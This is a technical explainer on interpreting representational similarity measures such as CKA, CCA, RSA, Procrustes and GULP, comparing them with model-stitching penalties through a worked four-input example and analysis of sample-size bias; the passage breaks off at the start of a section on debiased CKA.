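# Interpreting representational similarity measures such as CKA, and alternatives based on task performance

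## Similarity scores and layer substitution: definitions and a worked example

A representational similarity measure compares the activations of one layer in each of two neural networks on the same inputs and returns a single number. Machine-learning researchers use these measures to check whether two training runs ended with similar internals, or to find which layer of one architecture corresponds to which layer of another. Neuroscientists use them to compare artificial networks with brain recordings. The best-known measure in machine learning is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ranges from 0 to 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing networks, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the scores that practitioners often use.

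Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found it hard to say how a CKA of 0.9 differs from a CKA of 0.8, because CKA has no unit. They compared it with a measurement that does have one, the accuracy lost when the output of one network's early layers is fed into the later layers of a second network. If the combined network loses 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, then making this swap lowers accuracy on that dataset by at most 3 points.

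CKA measures representational similarity, which is how alike the activations are, while layer substitution measures functional similarity, which is how alike they are in what a network can do with them. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. To assess functional similarity, they asked whether network B can achieve its task using the representations of network A.

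### Layers, activations and the representation matrix

A feedforward network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new list. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. To compare two networks, a researcher runs the same n inputs through both and records the activations at a chosen layer of each. The first network's activations form a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs. The second network's activations form a matrix Y, with the inputs in the same order but possibly a different number of columns.

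Subtracting Y from X would be pointless even when they are the same size. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so column 5 of X has no particular connection with column 5 of Y. Two training runs that start from different random weights may also spread the same information over their units differently. Every similarity index has to account for these differences.

### Linear CKA, step by step

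CKA avoids the problem by first comparing inputs with each other within each network, then comparing the networks. The linear version has three steps.

1. Center both matrices: subtract from each column its mean over the n inputs.
2. Form the input-by-input similarity matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Both have n rows and n columns, however wide the layers are. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j.
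3. Take the normalised inner product of K and L: multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two matrices, where the length ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

In symbols:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The second form follows from an identity central to Kornblith and colleagues' argument. The matrix YᵀX holds the dot product of every unit in one network with every unit in the other, and the sum of its squared entries equals ⟨K, L⟩. Comparing the two patterns of similarity among inputs is therefore equivalent to comparing all pairs of units across the networks. Dividing this sum by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. Statisticians have known linear CKA as the RV coefficient since 1976. The "kernel" in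 CKA refers to the option of replacing the dot product in step 2 with another similarity function, but Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the linear version and a common nonlinear one in most of their experiments.

Step 3 is the formula for a cosine. If we write each centered similarity matrix as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors (*SOTAlign*, 2026). This gives the scale a literal reading, though not a very helpful one. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of more than 50 measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) point out that a cosine of 0.95, which looks close to perfect, still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. By the same conversion, a CKA of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees and a CKA of 0.8 an angle of about 37, in a space with n² dimensions. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that a reader can usually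 interpret a score directly only at the ends of its scale.

### What leaves CKA unchanged

An invariance of an index is a change to a representation that leaves the index's value unchanged. Adding a constant to a unit does not affect CKA, because step 1 removes the constant. Multiplying the whole matrix X by a positive number does not affect it either, because the factor cancels in the division. Rotating or reflecting the activations also leaves CKA unchanged. Either change multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning that QQᵀ is the identity, so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Reordering the units is a special case, so CKA does not depend on their order.

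Rescaling individual units changes CKA, and so does a general invertible linear map. Researchers have disagreed over whether a similarity index should change in these cases. Maithra Raghu and co-authors argued in 2017 that an index should be invariant to every invertible linear map, because the next layer can undo such a map. If the activations change from X to XA and the next layer's weights change from W to A⁻¹W, the product is still XW and the network computes the same function.

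Kornblith and colleagues made two objections to similarity indexes that are invariant to invertible linear maps. First, suppose a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and its activations for those inputs are linearly independent. An invertible linear map can turn any such representation into any other of the same width, so an index with this invariance gives all of them the same value. Second, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, makes progress first along the directions in which its input varies most, and networks that start from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions. On this view, the scale of a direction is evidence of what the network has learned, and an index with this invariance ignores it.

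Bansal and colleagues also doubt that rotations are the right set of transformations for a similarity measure to ignore. Shuffling the pixels of an image is an orthogonal transformation, so it does not change CKA, but it destroys the image's spatial layout. Removing useless units is not an orthogonal transformation and does change CKA, even though later layers do not need those units. In their example, appending 1,000 units of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, although all the useful information remains.

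### Other indices

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of units in one network that correlates best with a weighted sum of units in the other. It then finds the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and the score is the average of these correlations. CCA is invariant to all invertible linear maps, as Raghu and co-authors wanted. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the lowest-variance directions in each representation, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA to the rest. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but takes a weighted average, giving more weight to directions that more closely resemble the raw activations.

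The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two representations after rotating or reflecting one to bring it as close as possible to the other. Zero means a perfect match, and larger values mean less similarity.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the older method, from neuroscience. Like CKA, it builds a table of similarities or distances between inputs for each system and compares the two tables. RSA does not specify which distance measure to use or how to compare the tables, so its scores and invariances depend on those choices. The two methods are closely related. Xiong and colleagues study the distance ‖K − L‖ between centered similarity matrices, which uses the same inner product as CKA without the division, and note that one form of RSA, built on squared Euclidean distances, is proportional to this distance.

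### Stitching and the stitching penalty

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the swap in 2015, and its usual name is stitching. One network, the sender, supplies the early layers R. Another, the receiver, supplies the later layers T. Between them sits a small map s, the stitching layer, which translates the sender's activations into a form the receiver's later layers can use. For an input x the stitched network computes

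F(x) = T(s(R(x)))

The sender and the receiver stay frozen, and only s changes. Let 𝓛 be a loss on some task, for example the percentage of wrong answers, and let S be the set of stitching layers that the experimenter allows. The stitching penalty is

penalty = (the smallest 𝓛(T ∘ s ∘ R) over all s in S) − 𝓛(receiver)

where ∘ means that one function takes the output of the next as its input. A penalty of 3 points means that the stitched network makes 3 more mistakes per hundred inputs than the intact receiver. If the penalty is zero or less, the sender's layers serve the receiver at least as well as its own early layers did. The 2021 paper prints "non-negative" at this point, which reverses the sign, and Bansal and colleagues left the word in the conference version. The definition itself leaves no doubt about the direction, since a lower loss is better.

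Experimenters can't search all of S, so they fit s by gradient descent on training data and measure the penalty on separate test data. This is why the penalty in the 3-point example is given as "at most" 3 points. A fitted stitching layer that works proves that a simple translation exists, but one that fails may only reflect a poor fit.

Csiszárik and colleagues distinguish two ways of fitting s. In task loss matching, s is adjusted so that the stitched network does well on the task. The target can be the true labels or the receiver's own outputs, and they found little difference between the two. In direct matching, s is chosen to bring the sender's activations as close as possible to the receiver's on the same inputs, and ordinary least squares gives a formula for it. The task is used only afterwards, to measure how well the stitched network performs.

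The choice of S determines what the penalty can detect. Without a stitching layer, the swap would fail even between two networks that differ only in the order of their units. Bansal and colleagues found that the opposite extreme, retraining all the receiver's later layers, can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one. They use a single linear layer. For image networks, this is a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image. For transformers, it is a linear map applied to each token separately. To check that such a layer does not learn the task itself, they stitched in an untrained sender and got a high penalty, especially at late layers.

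A probe is a simple classifier trained directly on a representation, and its accuracy also gives a score for that representation. Bansal and colleagues prefer stitching for early layers because a linear classifier cannot yet extract the information in those layers, but a receiver's remaining layers can.

### The argument from interpretable units

The main argument for the penalty is that it has the same unit as the loss, so a penalty in accuracy is as easy to interpret as accuracy. This helps only if the loss is itself easy to interpret. Csiszárik and colleagues train on cross-entropy but often report accuracy relative to the receiver because they find it easier to interpret. The penalty can also show that a sender improves on the receiver's own layers. CKA cannot show that one representation is better than the other, because CKA(X, Y) equals CKA(Y, X).

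A drawback of stitching is that it depends on a task. *Do Neural Networks Trained with Topological Features Learn Different Internal Representations?* (2022) describes stitching as "very task-centric" and uses it alongside CKA, which can reflect any structure in the activations, whether or not the receiver's later layers depend on it. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but reply that networks seem to learn similar representations for many natural tasks. They also softened their main claim between versions of their paper. The preprint calls stitching a much better suited tool for studying representations, while the conference version says it can be better suited in various scenarios.

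### A worked example on four inputs

A case small enough to compute by hand shows how the two kinds of number come apart. Take four inputs and three patterns of activation over them:

u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2
u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2
u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

Each pattern sums to zero, so centering changes nothing. Each has length 1, and the dot product of any two is zero. The receiver A has two units with activations √3·u₁ and u₂, and the sender B has two with activations √3·u₁ and u₃. So the networks share their stronger unit and differ in the weaker one.

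| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 |

Both networks map the four inputs to the corners of the same rectangle, except that the corners for inputs 3 and 4 are swapped.

For CKA, the dot product of each input with itself is 1 in both networks. The six pairs of different inputs have the following similarities.

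| Pair of inputs | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing gives 4 from the diagonal and 2.5 from the six pairs. Each pair occurs twice in a symmetric matrix, so the total is 4 + 2 × 2.5 = 9. The squared entries of each matrix add up to 4 + 6 = 10, so each matrix has length √10, and CKA is 9/(√10 · √10) = 9/10.

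Suppose first that A's task is to report the sign of u₁. A's later layers use only unit 1, which is identical in B. If the stitching layer passes B's activations through unchanged, the stitched network classifies all four inputs correctly, so the penalty is zero.

Now suppose the task is to give the sign of u₂, so the correct answers are plus, minus, plus, minus. A's second unit has the correct sign for all four inputs, but B has no such unit. The stitching layer can be any affine map (weighted sums of B's two units plus constants), so the stitched network's answer is the sign of some expression w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + c, where b₁ and b₂ are B's activations. Inputs 1 and 3 are at opposite corners of B's rectangle, and their activations cancel when added, so the expression's values for these inputs sum to 2c. The task requires both values to be positive, so 2c must be positive. Inputs 2 and 4 are also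 at opposite corners, but their values must both be negative, which requires 2c to be negative. Therefore no affine stitching layer gets all four right. The expression b₁/√3 + b₂ − 1/2 gets three right, since it is positive for input 1 and negative for the rest, which is wrong only for input 3. Accuracy drops from 100% to 75%, a penalty of 25 points, while CKA is still 0.9.

Those 25 points are the penalty for the best affine layer, but the usual fitting methods would not find that layer. Direct matching uses least squares to predict u₂ from u₁, u₃ and a constant. Since u₂ is uncorrelated with all of them, the best prediction is zero for every input, which gives the receiver's later layers no information to use. Task loss matching with cross-entropy also results in even odds on every input. The measured penalty can therefore exceed the defined one, even with perfect optimisation, when the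 fitting loss differs from the reported loss.

The penalty falls to zero if the stitching layer can multiply activations. The product of B's two activations on each input is (√3/2)·u₂, which is A's missing unit up to a constant factor, so such a layer recovers u₂ exactly. Whether B "contains" u₂ therefore depends on how much computation the stitching layer is allowed to do, and B does not contain it if the layer must be affine.

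The final case moves the factor √3 from the first pattern to the second in both networks, so that A holds u₁ and √3·u₂ while B holds u₁ and √3·u₃. The units carry the same patterns as before, at different relative strengths. The inner product of the similarity matrices falls from 9 to 1 while their lengths stay at √10, so CKA falls to 1/10. No penalty changes, because the next layer could undo this rescaling by adjusting its weights, and an affine stitching layer can too. The table adds the other indices, with RSA computed as the correlation between the squared distances of the six pairs.

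| | √3 on the shared pattern | √3 on the differing patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| CCA and SVCCA (average correlation) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| RSA | 0.79 | −0.93 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = identical) | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| Penalty, sign of u₁, affine layer | 0 points | 0 points |
| Penalty, sign of u₂, affine layer | 25 points | 25 points |
| Penalty, sign of u₂, layer that can multiply | 0 points | 0 points |

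*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes in general terms how unequal scaling, duplicated units and redundant units all shift linear CKA. Duplicating a unit has the same effect here as scaling it, since k identical copies contribute as much to the similarity matrix as one copy multiplied by √k. If A and B each hold k copies of u₁ and one copy of their own second pattern, CKA is k²/(k² + 1), which is 0.8 for two copies and 0.9 for three. This gives an exact answer to the question of 2021 for this pair of networks. CKA rises from 0.8 to 0.9 when each network gains one more copy of a unit that both already had, which changes neither network's ability to do the other's task.

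## What a CKA value means in mathematical terms

Adding copies of a shared unit raises CKA because CKA weights each direction in a layer by the variance along it. Kornblith and colleagues made this weighting explicit by writing CKA as a sum over pairs of directions, one from each network. A later derivation of the same formula from prediction tasks makes a value such as 0.9 easier to interpret.

### Overlaps between principal directions

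The first principal direction of a layer is the weighted sum of its units, with squared weights adding up to 1, that varies most over the inputs. The second varies most among the directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Each input has a value along direction i. Scaling these n values to length 1 gives a pattern eᵢ. Their squared length before scaling, λᵢ, is n times the variance along the direction. In the language of linear algebra, the patterns are the eigenvectors of K = XXᵀ and the λᵢ are its eigenvalues. Writing fⱼ and μⱼ for the patterns and eigenvalues of the second network,

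CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨eᵢ, fⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

The factor ⟨eᵢ, fⱼ⟩² is the squared correlation between two patterns. In the four-input example, both networks have eigenvalues 3 and 1, and only their first patterns overlap, so CKA is 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9.

CKA multiplies the two eigenvalues, so it weights a shared direction by the square of its variance. Suppose two layers each have 51 principal directions, one with variance 20 and fifty with variance 1, and share only the large one. CKA is then 400/450, or 0.89, although the shared direction carries only 20/70, or 29%, of each layer's variance.

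CCA leaves out the weights. In the version that averages squared correlations, with p the width of the narrower layer,

CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨eᵢ, fⱼ⟩² / p

and the two 51-direction layers score 1/51, or 0.02. CCA, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, treats two layers as similar when they span the same linear subspace.

CKA can also fall below 1 when the directions match perfectly. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) note in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* that CKA then reduces to the cosine between the two lists of eigenvalues. For example, if two networks share the same two directions, but one has variances 3 and 1 along them and the other has 1 and 3, CKA is 0.6.

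Whether the weighting is reasonable depends on which directions trained networks share. Kornblith and colleagues checked this on two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. They multiplied each principal pattern of the first network by the second network's similarity matrix. If the pattern is also a principal pattern of the second network, the multiplication changes its length but not its direction. The two networks' matrices acted alike on the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, but there were far fewer of these shared directions than units in the layers. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. A high CKA between such networks is therefore mostly evidence about those ten or so directions.

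### Why CCA fails for wide layers

Kornblith and colleagues proved their objection about wide layers. Let X and Y be n × p matrices of rank n, which requires p ≥ n. If a similarity index s satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every Z and every invertible A, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

To prove this, we add p − n rows to X and to Y to form invertible square matrices X′ and Y′, which is possible because the n rows of each are linearly independent. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′. The top n rows of this equation give XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z). Centering lowers the highest possible rank to n − 1, but the same argument applies.

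A trained layer and a random layer of that width therefore get the same score. Layers this wide are common. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than the training set has images, so an index with this invariance would need more examples than the network was trained on.

With four centered inputs, the theorem applies once each network has three independent units. If we add a faint third unit to each network, 0.1·u₃ to A and 0.1·u₂ to B, CCA rises from 0.5 to 1, as it would for any two networks with three independent units. CKA stays at 0.90 because the new unit has only a hundredth of the variance of the unit it matches. But the faint units matter for substitution. An affine stitching layer can multiply B's copy of u₂ by ten, which reduces the penalty on the task "sign of u₂" from 25 points to zero.

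### Agreement between linear readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) derives CKA from prediction tasks instead of geometry. The derivation compares the outputs of linear predictors, or readouts, trained on each layer for the same task. It has four steps.

1. **The readout problem.** A target z lists one desired output for each of the n inputs. A readout with weights w produces the outputs Xw. The weights maximise (1/n)·zᵀXw − ½·wᵀGw, where the first term rewards agreement with the target and the second is a penalty. The penalty matrix is G = aC + bI, where C = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix of the units. The number a sets the cost of large outputs and b the cost of large weights.
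2. **The solution.** Setting the gradient to zero gives w = (1/n)·G⁻¹Xᵀz. CKA corresponds to a = 0, where the weights simplify to Xᵀz/(nb). Each unit's weight is then proportional to its covariance with the target.
3. **The kernel.** The outputs are Xw = XXᵀz/(nb), which is Kz up to a constant. So the output for one input is a sum of all the targets, each weighted by the similarity between its input and the given one. The second network's outputs are Lz up to the same constant, and the inner product of the two sets of outputs is proportional to zᵀKLz.
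4. **The average over tasks.** Let the entries of z be random, with mean zero, variance 1 and no correlation between inputs. The expected value of zᵀKLz is then the trace of KL, which equals ⟨K, L⟩, the numerator of CKA.

Dividing by the typical size of each network's outputs gives

CKA = E⟨Xw, Yv⟩ / √(E‖Xw‖² · E‖Yv‖²)

where v is the weight vector for the second network and E is the average over targets. This is a ratio of averages, so tasks with large outputs count for more than tasks with small ones.

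The formula lets us read CKA as a measure of how much the two networks' readouts differ, which is more useful than reading it as an angle. If each network's readouts are scaled so that their average squared size is 1, the average squared difference between the two networks' readouts is 2(1 − CKA). A drop in CKA from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore doubles this difference, from 0.2 to 0.4.

In the four-input example, tossing a coin to set each input's target to +1 or −1 makes the targets uncorrelated. There are 16 equally likely outcomes, few enough to write out the average in full. In the table, nb = 1.

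| Labels | Outcomes | Inner product of outputs | Squared size, A | Squared size, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs 1, 2 against 3, 4 (u₁) | 2 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Inputs 1, 3 against 2, 4 (u₂) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Inputs 1, 4 against 2, 3 (u₃) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One input against three | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The averages again give CKA = 9/10. All of the agreement comes from u₁. The eight outcomes in the fifth row contribute only because each labelling is partly correlated with u₁. B's readout outputs zero for every input on u₂, and A's does the same on u₃. The same facts produced penalties of 0 and 25 points on the two tasks, but the average merges them into one number.

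### Best and worst tasks

Besides the average, one can compute the extremes of the inner product. Harvey and colleagues show that, among targets of length 1, its highest and lowest values are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(KL + LK), with both matrices scaled as in step 3. In the example, the highest value is 9, reached at u₁, and the lowest is 0, reached at u₂ and u₃.

The lowest inner product between two layers' readouts, across targets, can be negative even when CKA is high. Take two layers with one unit each, whose activations are scaled to length 1 and correlate at 0.95. Their CKA is the squared correlation, 0.90. The inner product is 0.93 for the best target and −0.02 for the worst, which correlates positively with one unit and negatively with the other. On that worst target, the two readouts mostly have opposite signs, but both are small.

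### GULP, a distance in units of prediction

Changing the penalty in step 1 gives other similarity indices. The table shows how strongly each readout reproduces a target pattern that has variance s in the layer.

| Index | Penalty matrix G | What the readout is | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | bI | weights proportional to covariance | proportional to s |
| GULP | C + γI | ridge regression with penalty γ | s / (s + γ) |
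| CCA | C | ordinary least squares | 1 |

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights. As the penalty's strength, γ, grows, the ridge readout approaches that of CKA, apart from overall scale. Kornblith and colleagues found the same continuum from CCA to CKA in 2019, but they saw little use for the intermediate measures, since choosing γ takes a lot of computation and makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous.

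In *GULP* (short for "GULP is Uniform Linear Probing"), Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) took the opposite view and treated γ as part of what they were measuring. They first center both representations and scale them to an average squared length of 1. For a given target, they fit a ridge regression on each representation and take the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of predictions. The GULP distance is the largest such difference over all targets whose mean square is at most 1. Unlike CKA, the distance is in the units of whatever the regressions predict.

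Their formula gives an upper bound on this maximum, but it can be far above it. Their proof takes the maximum separately for each input, so the target can change from one input to the next. This gives the sum of squared differences over a complete set of orthogonal targets, whereas a single target can reach only the largest term in that sum. Harvey and colleagues identify the formula as the expected squared difference between the predictions, summed over the inputs, for uncorrelated targets of variance 1.

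The four-input networks already have the required scale. Their squared GULP distances are:

| Ridge penalty γ | √3 on the shared pattern (CKA 0.90) | √3 on the differing patterns (CKA 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.85 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The strengths of the units matter a great deal with a penalty of γ = 1, as with CKA, but not with no penalty, as with CCA. For the first pair at γ = 1, the worst target is u₂, scaled to labels of +1 and −1. The regression on A predicts +0.2 or −0.2 and the regression on B predicts 0, so the true worst-case distance is 0.2, whereas the formula gives √0.08, or about 0.28.

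A difference of 0.2 between predictions is easy to understand when the labels have size 1, but it does not necessarily mean that their accuracy differs. For example, suppose the target is +1 for input 1, −1 for input 2 and 0 for the others, and γ is 0. The regression on A predicts (½, −½, ½, −½) and the regression on B predicts (½, −½, −½, ½). Both are wrong by ½ on every input, yet their predictions differ by 1 on inputs 3 and 4. A small GULP distance guarantees similar errors, because the gap between two root-mean-square errors cannot exceed the root-mean-square difference between the predictions. When the distance is large, the errors may or may not be similar, and the distance does not show which representation is better.

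Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 pretrained image classifiers. They used 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to compute the distance between every pair of networks. They then gave 5,000 images random numbers as labels, fitted a ridge regression on each network, and measured how far the predictions differed on 3,000 further images. For each value of the ridge penalty, GULP with the same γ ranked the pairs by this difference more accurately than CKA, CCA or PWCCA did. This confirms that the mathematical result holds when the distances are estimated from samples. It is weak evidence about practical tasks, because GULP's formula averages over random labels of this kind.

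### The Procrustes bound

The orthogonal Procrustes distance looks like pure geometry, since it measures what remains after the best rotation. Harvey and colleagues show that it also limits how far readouts can differ. Scale both representations to a total squared length of 1, let P be the Procrustes distance between them, and let D be the average squared difference between their CKA-type readouts, summed over the inputs. Then

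P⁴/R ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

R is the participation ratio of K − L, defined as R = (Σ|δᵢ|)²/Σδᵢ², where the δᵢ are the eigenvalues of K − L. It equals m when the difference is spread evenly over m directions and is smaller when a few directions dominate. If K and L have the same trace, R is at least 2.

If P is small, D must also be small, so two layers that nearly match after rotation support nearly the same readouts on average. A small D guarantees a small P only when R is small. Two pairs with almost the same CKA illustrate this.

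| | CKA | P² (maximum 2) | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-input networks | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 51-direction layers that share one direction | 0.89 | 1.43 | 100 | 0.020 |

The second pair differs in fifty directions on each side. Each difference is too weak to affect the average readout much, but the Procrustes distance adds them up. It is therefore the stricter measure. Consistent with this, Nathan Cloos and co-authors observed that a high Procrustes similarity implied a high CKA in practice.

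*Contravariance Theory* shows that, conversely, high linear CKA implies high Procrustes similarity when rescaling is allowed. The bound indicates how high CKA has to be. R cannot exceed the number of directions in the difference, so P must shrink to zero as CKA approaches 1. But with a hundred such directions, a CKA of 0.89 is far too low to guarantee high Procrustes similarity.

### How far the readout interpretation holds

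By 2026 this interpretation was widely accepted. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats the connection between linear readouts and RSA, CKA and Procrustes as established, and adds that nobody meant these measures to show that two systems share a mechanism. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found a close empirical match between CKA and the information that a rotation and a rescaling can carry from one representation to another, though only in fully connected networks. The interpretation still depends on several assumptions.

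The least realistic assumption is that targets are uncorrelated between inputs. It means that knowing the label of one photograph of a cat doesn't help predict the label of a nearly identical photograph. When a layer has fewer units (p) than there are inputs (n), a least-squares readout explains on average only a fraction p/n of a random target's variance, which is 0.6% for 64 units and 10,000 images. So CKA mostly averages the agreement between predictions that explain almost none of the target's variance.

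Harvey and colleagues account for more realistic targets by adding a matrix K_z that records how the target values for each pair of inputs vary together. The average agreement then becomes the trace of K·K_z·L. They sketch the case of targets that vary smoothly over the inputs but leave its study to later work. The choice of K_z can greatly change the result. In the four-input example, agreement would be perfect if all the tasks resembled u₁ and zero if they all resembled u₂.

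Boix-Adserà and colleagues repeated their regression experiment with a real target, predicting people's ages from photographs of their faces. GULP did much better than the older indices when the regression used a ridge penalty of 1 or of one millionth. At the two penalties in between, it only tied with CKA and Procrustes, and the best γ no longer exactly matched the regression's penalty. These results are encouraging for GULP, but they come from a single run on one task.

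Averaging over tasks is a separate problem, and no choice of K_z removes it unless that choice narrows the tasks to one. For a single known task, comparing each layer directly with the task makes more sense. Insulla and colleagues give this form of kernel alignment, which for a target z is zᵀKz/(‖K‖‖z‖²). In the four-input example, both networks score 0.95 for u₁. For u₂, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0, even though the CKA between A and B is 0.9.

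The readout is also unusual. Harvey and colleagues call it optimal, which is correct for an objective that penalizes large weights but not large outputs. Each unit's weight is set independently of the other units, so three copies of a unit produce three times the output of one. This is why duplicated units raised CKA in the four-input example. Least squares, like a later layer of the network, can split the weight among the copies and keep the output the same. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence of a functional difference, and *Contravariance Theory* proves that two networks can compute exactly the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero.

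Finally, most later layers are not linear. Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested a mildly nonlinear readout by replacing ridge regression with logistic regression, which passes a linear readout through a curve to predict one of two classes. Even with this small change, GULP predicted the results no better than the older indices. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that none of these measures suits representations that lie on strongly curved surfaces.

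Insulla and colleagues prove a result that does cover nonlinear later layers. Let r be the receiver's mean squared error on the task, and let Ã be the mean squared error left after predicting the receiver's activations from the sender's by linear regression. Let κ be the largest factor by which the receiver's later layers can magnify a difference in their input. With the best linear stitching layer,

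stitched error ≤ r + κ²Ã + 2κ√(Ã·r)

They conclude that alignment implies good stitching, but not the reverse. However, "alignment" here means a small Ã, which is a regression error in the receiver's units, not CKA.

In the four-input example, Ã is 0.25, the mean square of the missing u₂. A's later layers must double u₂ to turn it into labels of +1 and −1, so κ is 2 and the bound is 4 × 0.25 = 1. This equals the error of the best linear stitching layer, which can only predict 0 for every input. For the task u₁, the bound is 0.33 and the true error is 0. Moving the factor √3 to the differing patterns triples Ã, but the later layers then need to magnify u₂ less, so its bound is still 1. The same change lowers CKA from 0.9 to 0.1, because the CKA formula has no term corresponding to κ.

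## How sample size and layer width change the score

A CKA value also depends on the number of inputs and the width of the layers. With few inputs and wide layers, two unrelated representations can score close to 1. Interpreting a raw value therefore requires a null baseline, which is the value that unrelated representations would get under the same conditions.

### The score of two unrelated representations

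Suppose two layers each have p units and receive the same n inputs, and every activation is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We can then approximate their CKA from the typical size of the entries of K and L.

1. A diagonal entry of K is the dot product of an input's activations with themselves. It is a sum of p squares, so it is about p.
2. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products of independent numbers. It has mean 0 and variance p, so its square is about p.
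3. K has n diagonal entries and about n² others, so ‖K‖² ≈ np² + n²p = np(n + p). The same holds for L.
4. In ⟨K, L⟩, the diagonal contributes about np². The off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive and roughly cancel.

Dividing gives

CKA ≈ np² / (np(n + p)) = p/(n + p)

The baseline is 0.5 with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and 0.89 with 512 inputs and 4,096 units. Lowering it to 0.01 for a 4,096-unit layer would take about 400,000 inputs.

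*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives the baseline for layers of different widths p₁ and p₂ as 1/√((1 + n/p₁)(1 + n/p₂)), where n is the number of inputs. The baseline approaches 1 only if both layers have many more units than n. If one layer has exactly n units, the baseline cannot exceed 0.71, however wide the other layer is.

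Width also inflates the score of networks that really are similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* considers two layers in which each unit has a partly correlated counterpart in the other network, and proves that raw CKA tends to 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true similarity. Repeating the four steps above for this case gives the size of the effect. If b is the baseline p/(n + p), then

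raw CKA ≈ b + (1 − b) × true CKA

where the true CKA is the value with unlimited inputs. The range from 0 to 1 shrinks to the range from b to 1. What separates 0.8 from 0.9 then depends on the experiment.

| Inputs | Units per layer | Baseline | True CKA if raw CKA is 0.8 | True CKA if raw CKA is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 64 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
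| 512 | 4,096 | 0.89 | below the baseline | 0.10 |

Trained layers usually have a lower baseline than p/(n + p), because their activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The baseline for two such layers is about γ/(n + γ), where γ = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is the participation ratio of the variances λᵢ along a layer's principal directions. This ratio is an effective number of directions. The earlier layer with one direction of variance 20 and fifty of variance 1 has a γ of 10.9, so its baseline with 512 inputs is 0.02. If all 51 directions had equal variance, the baseline would be 0.09.

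### Debiased CKA

The bias comes from the diagonals of K and L. Every input is very similar to itself, regardless of what the network has learned. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, the diagonal entries are about 1,000 and the others are typically about 32. The diagonal contains a thousandth of the matrix's entries but accounts for half of the sum of their squares.

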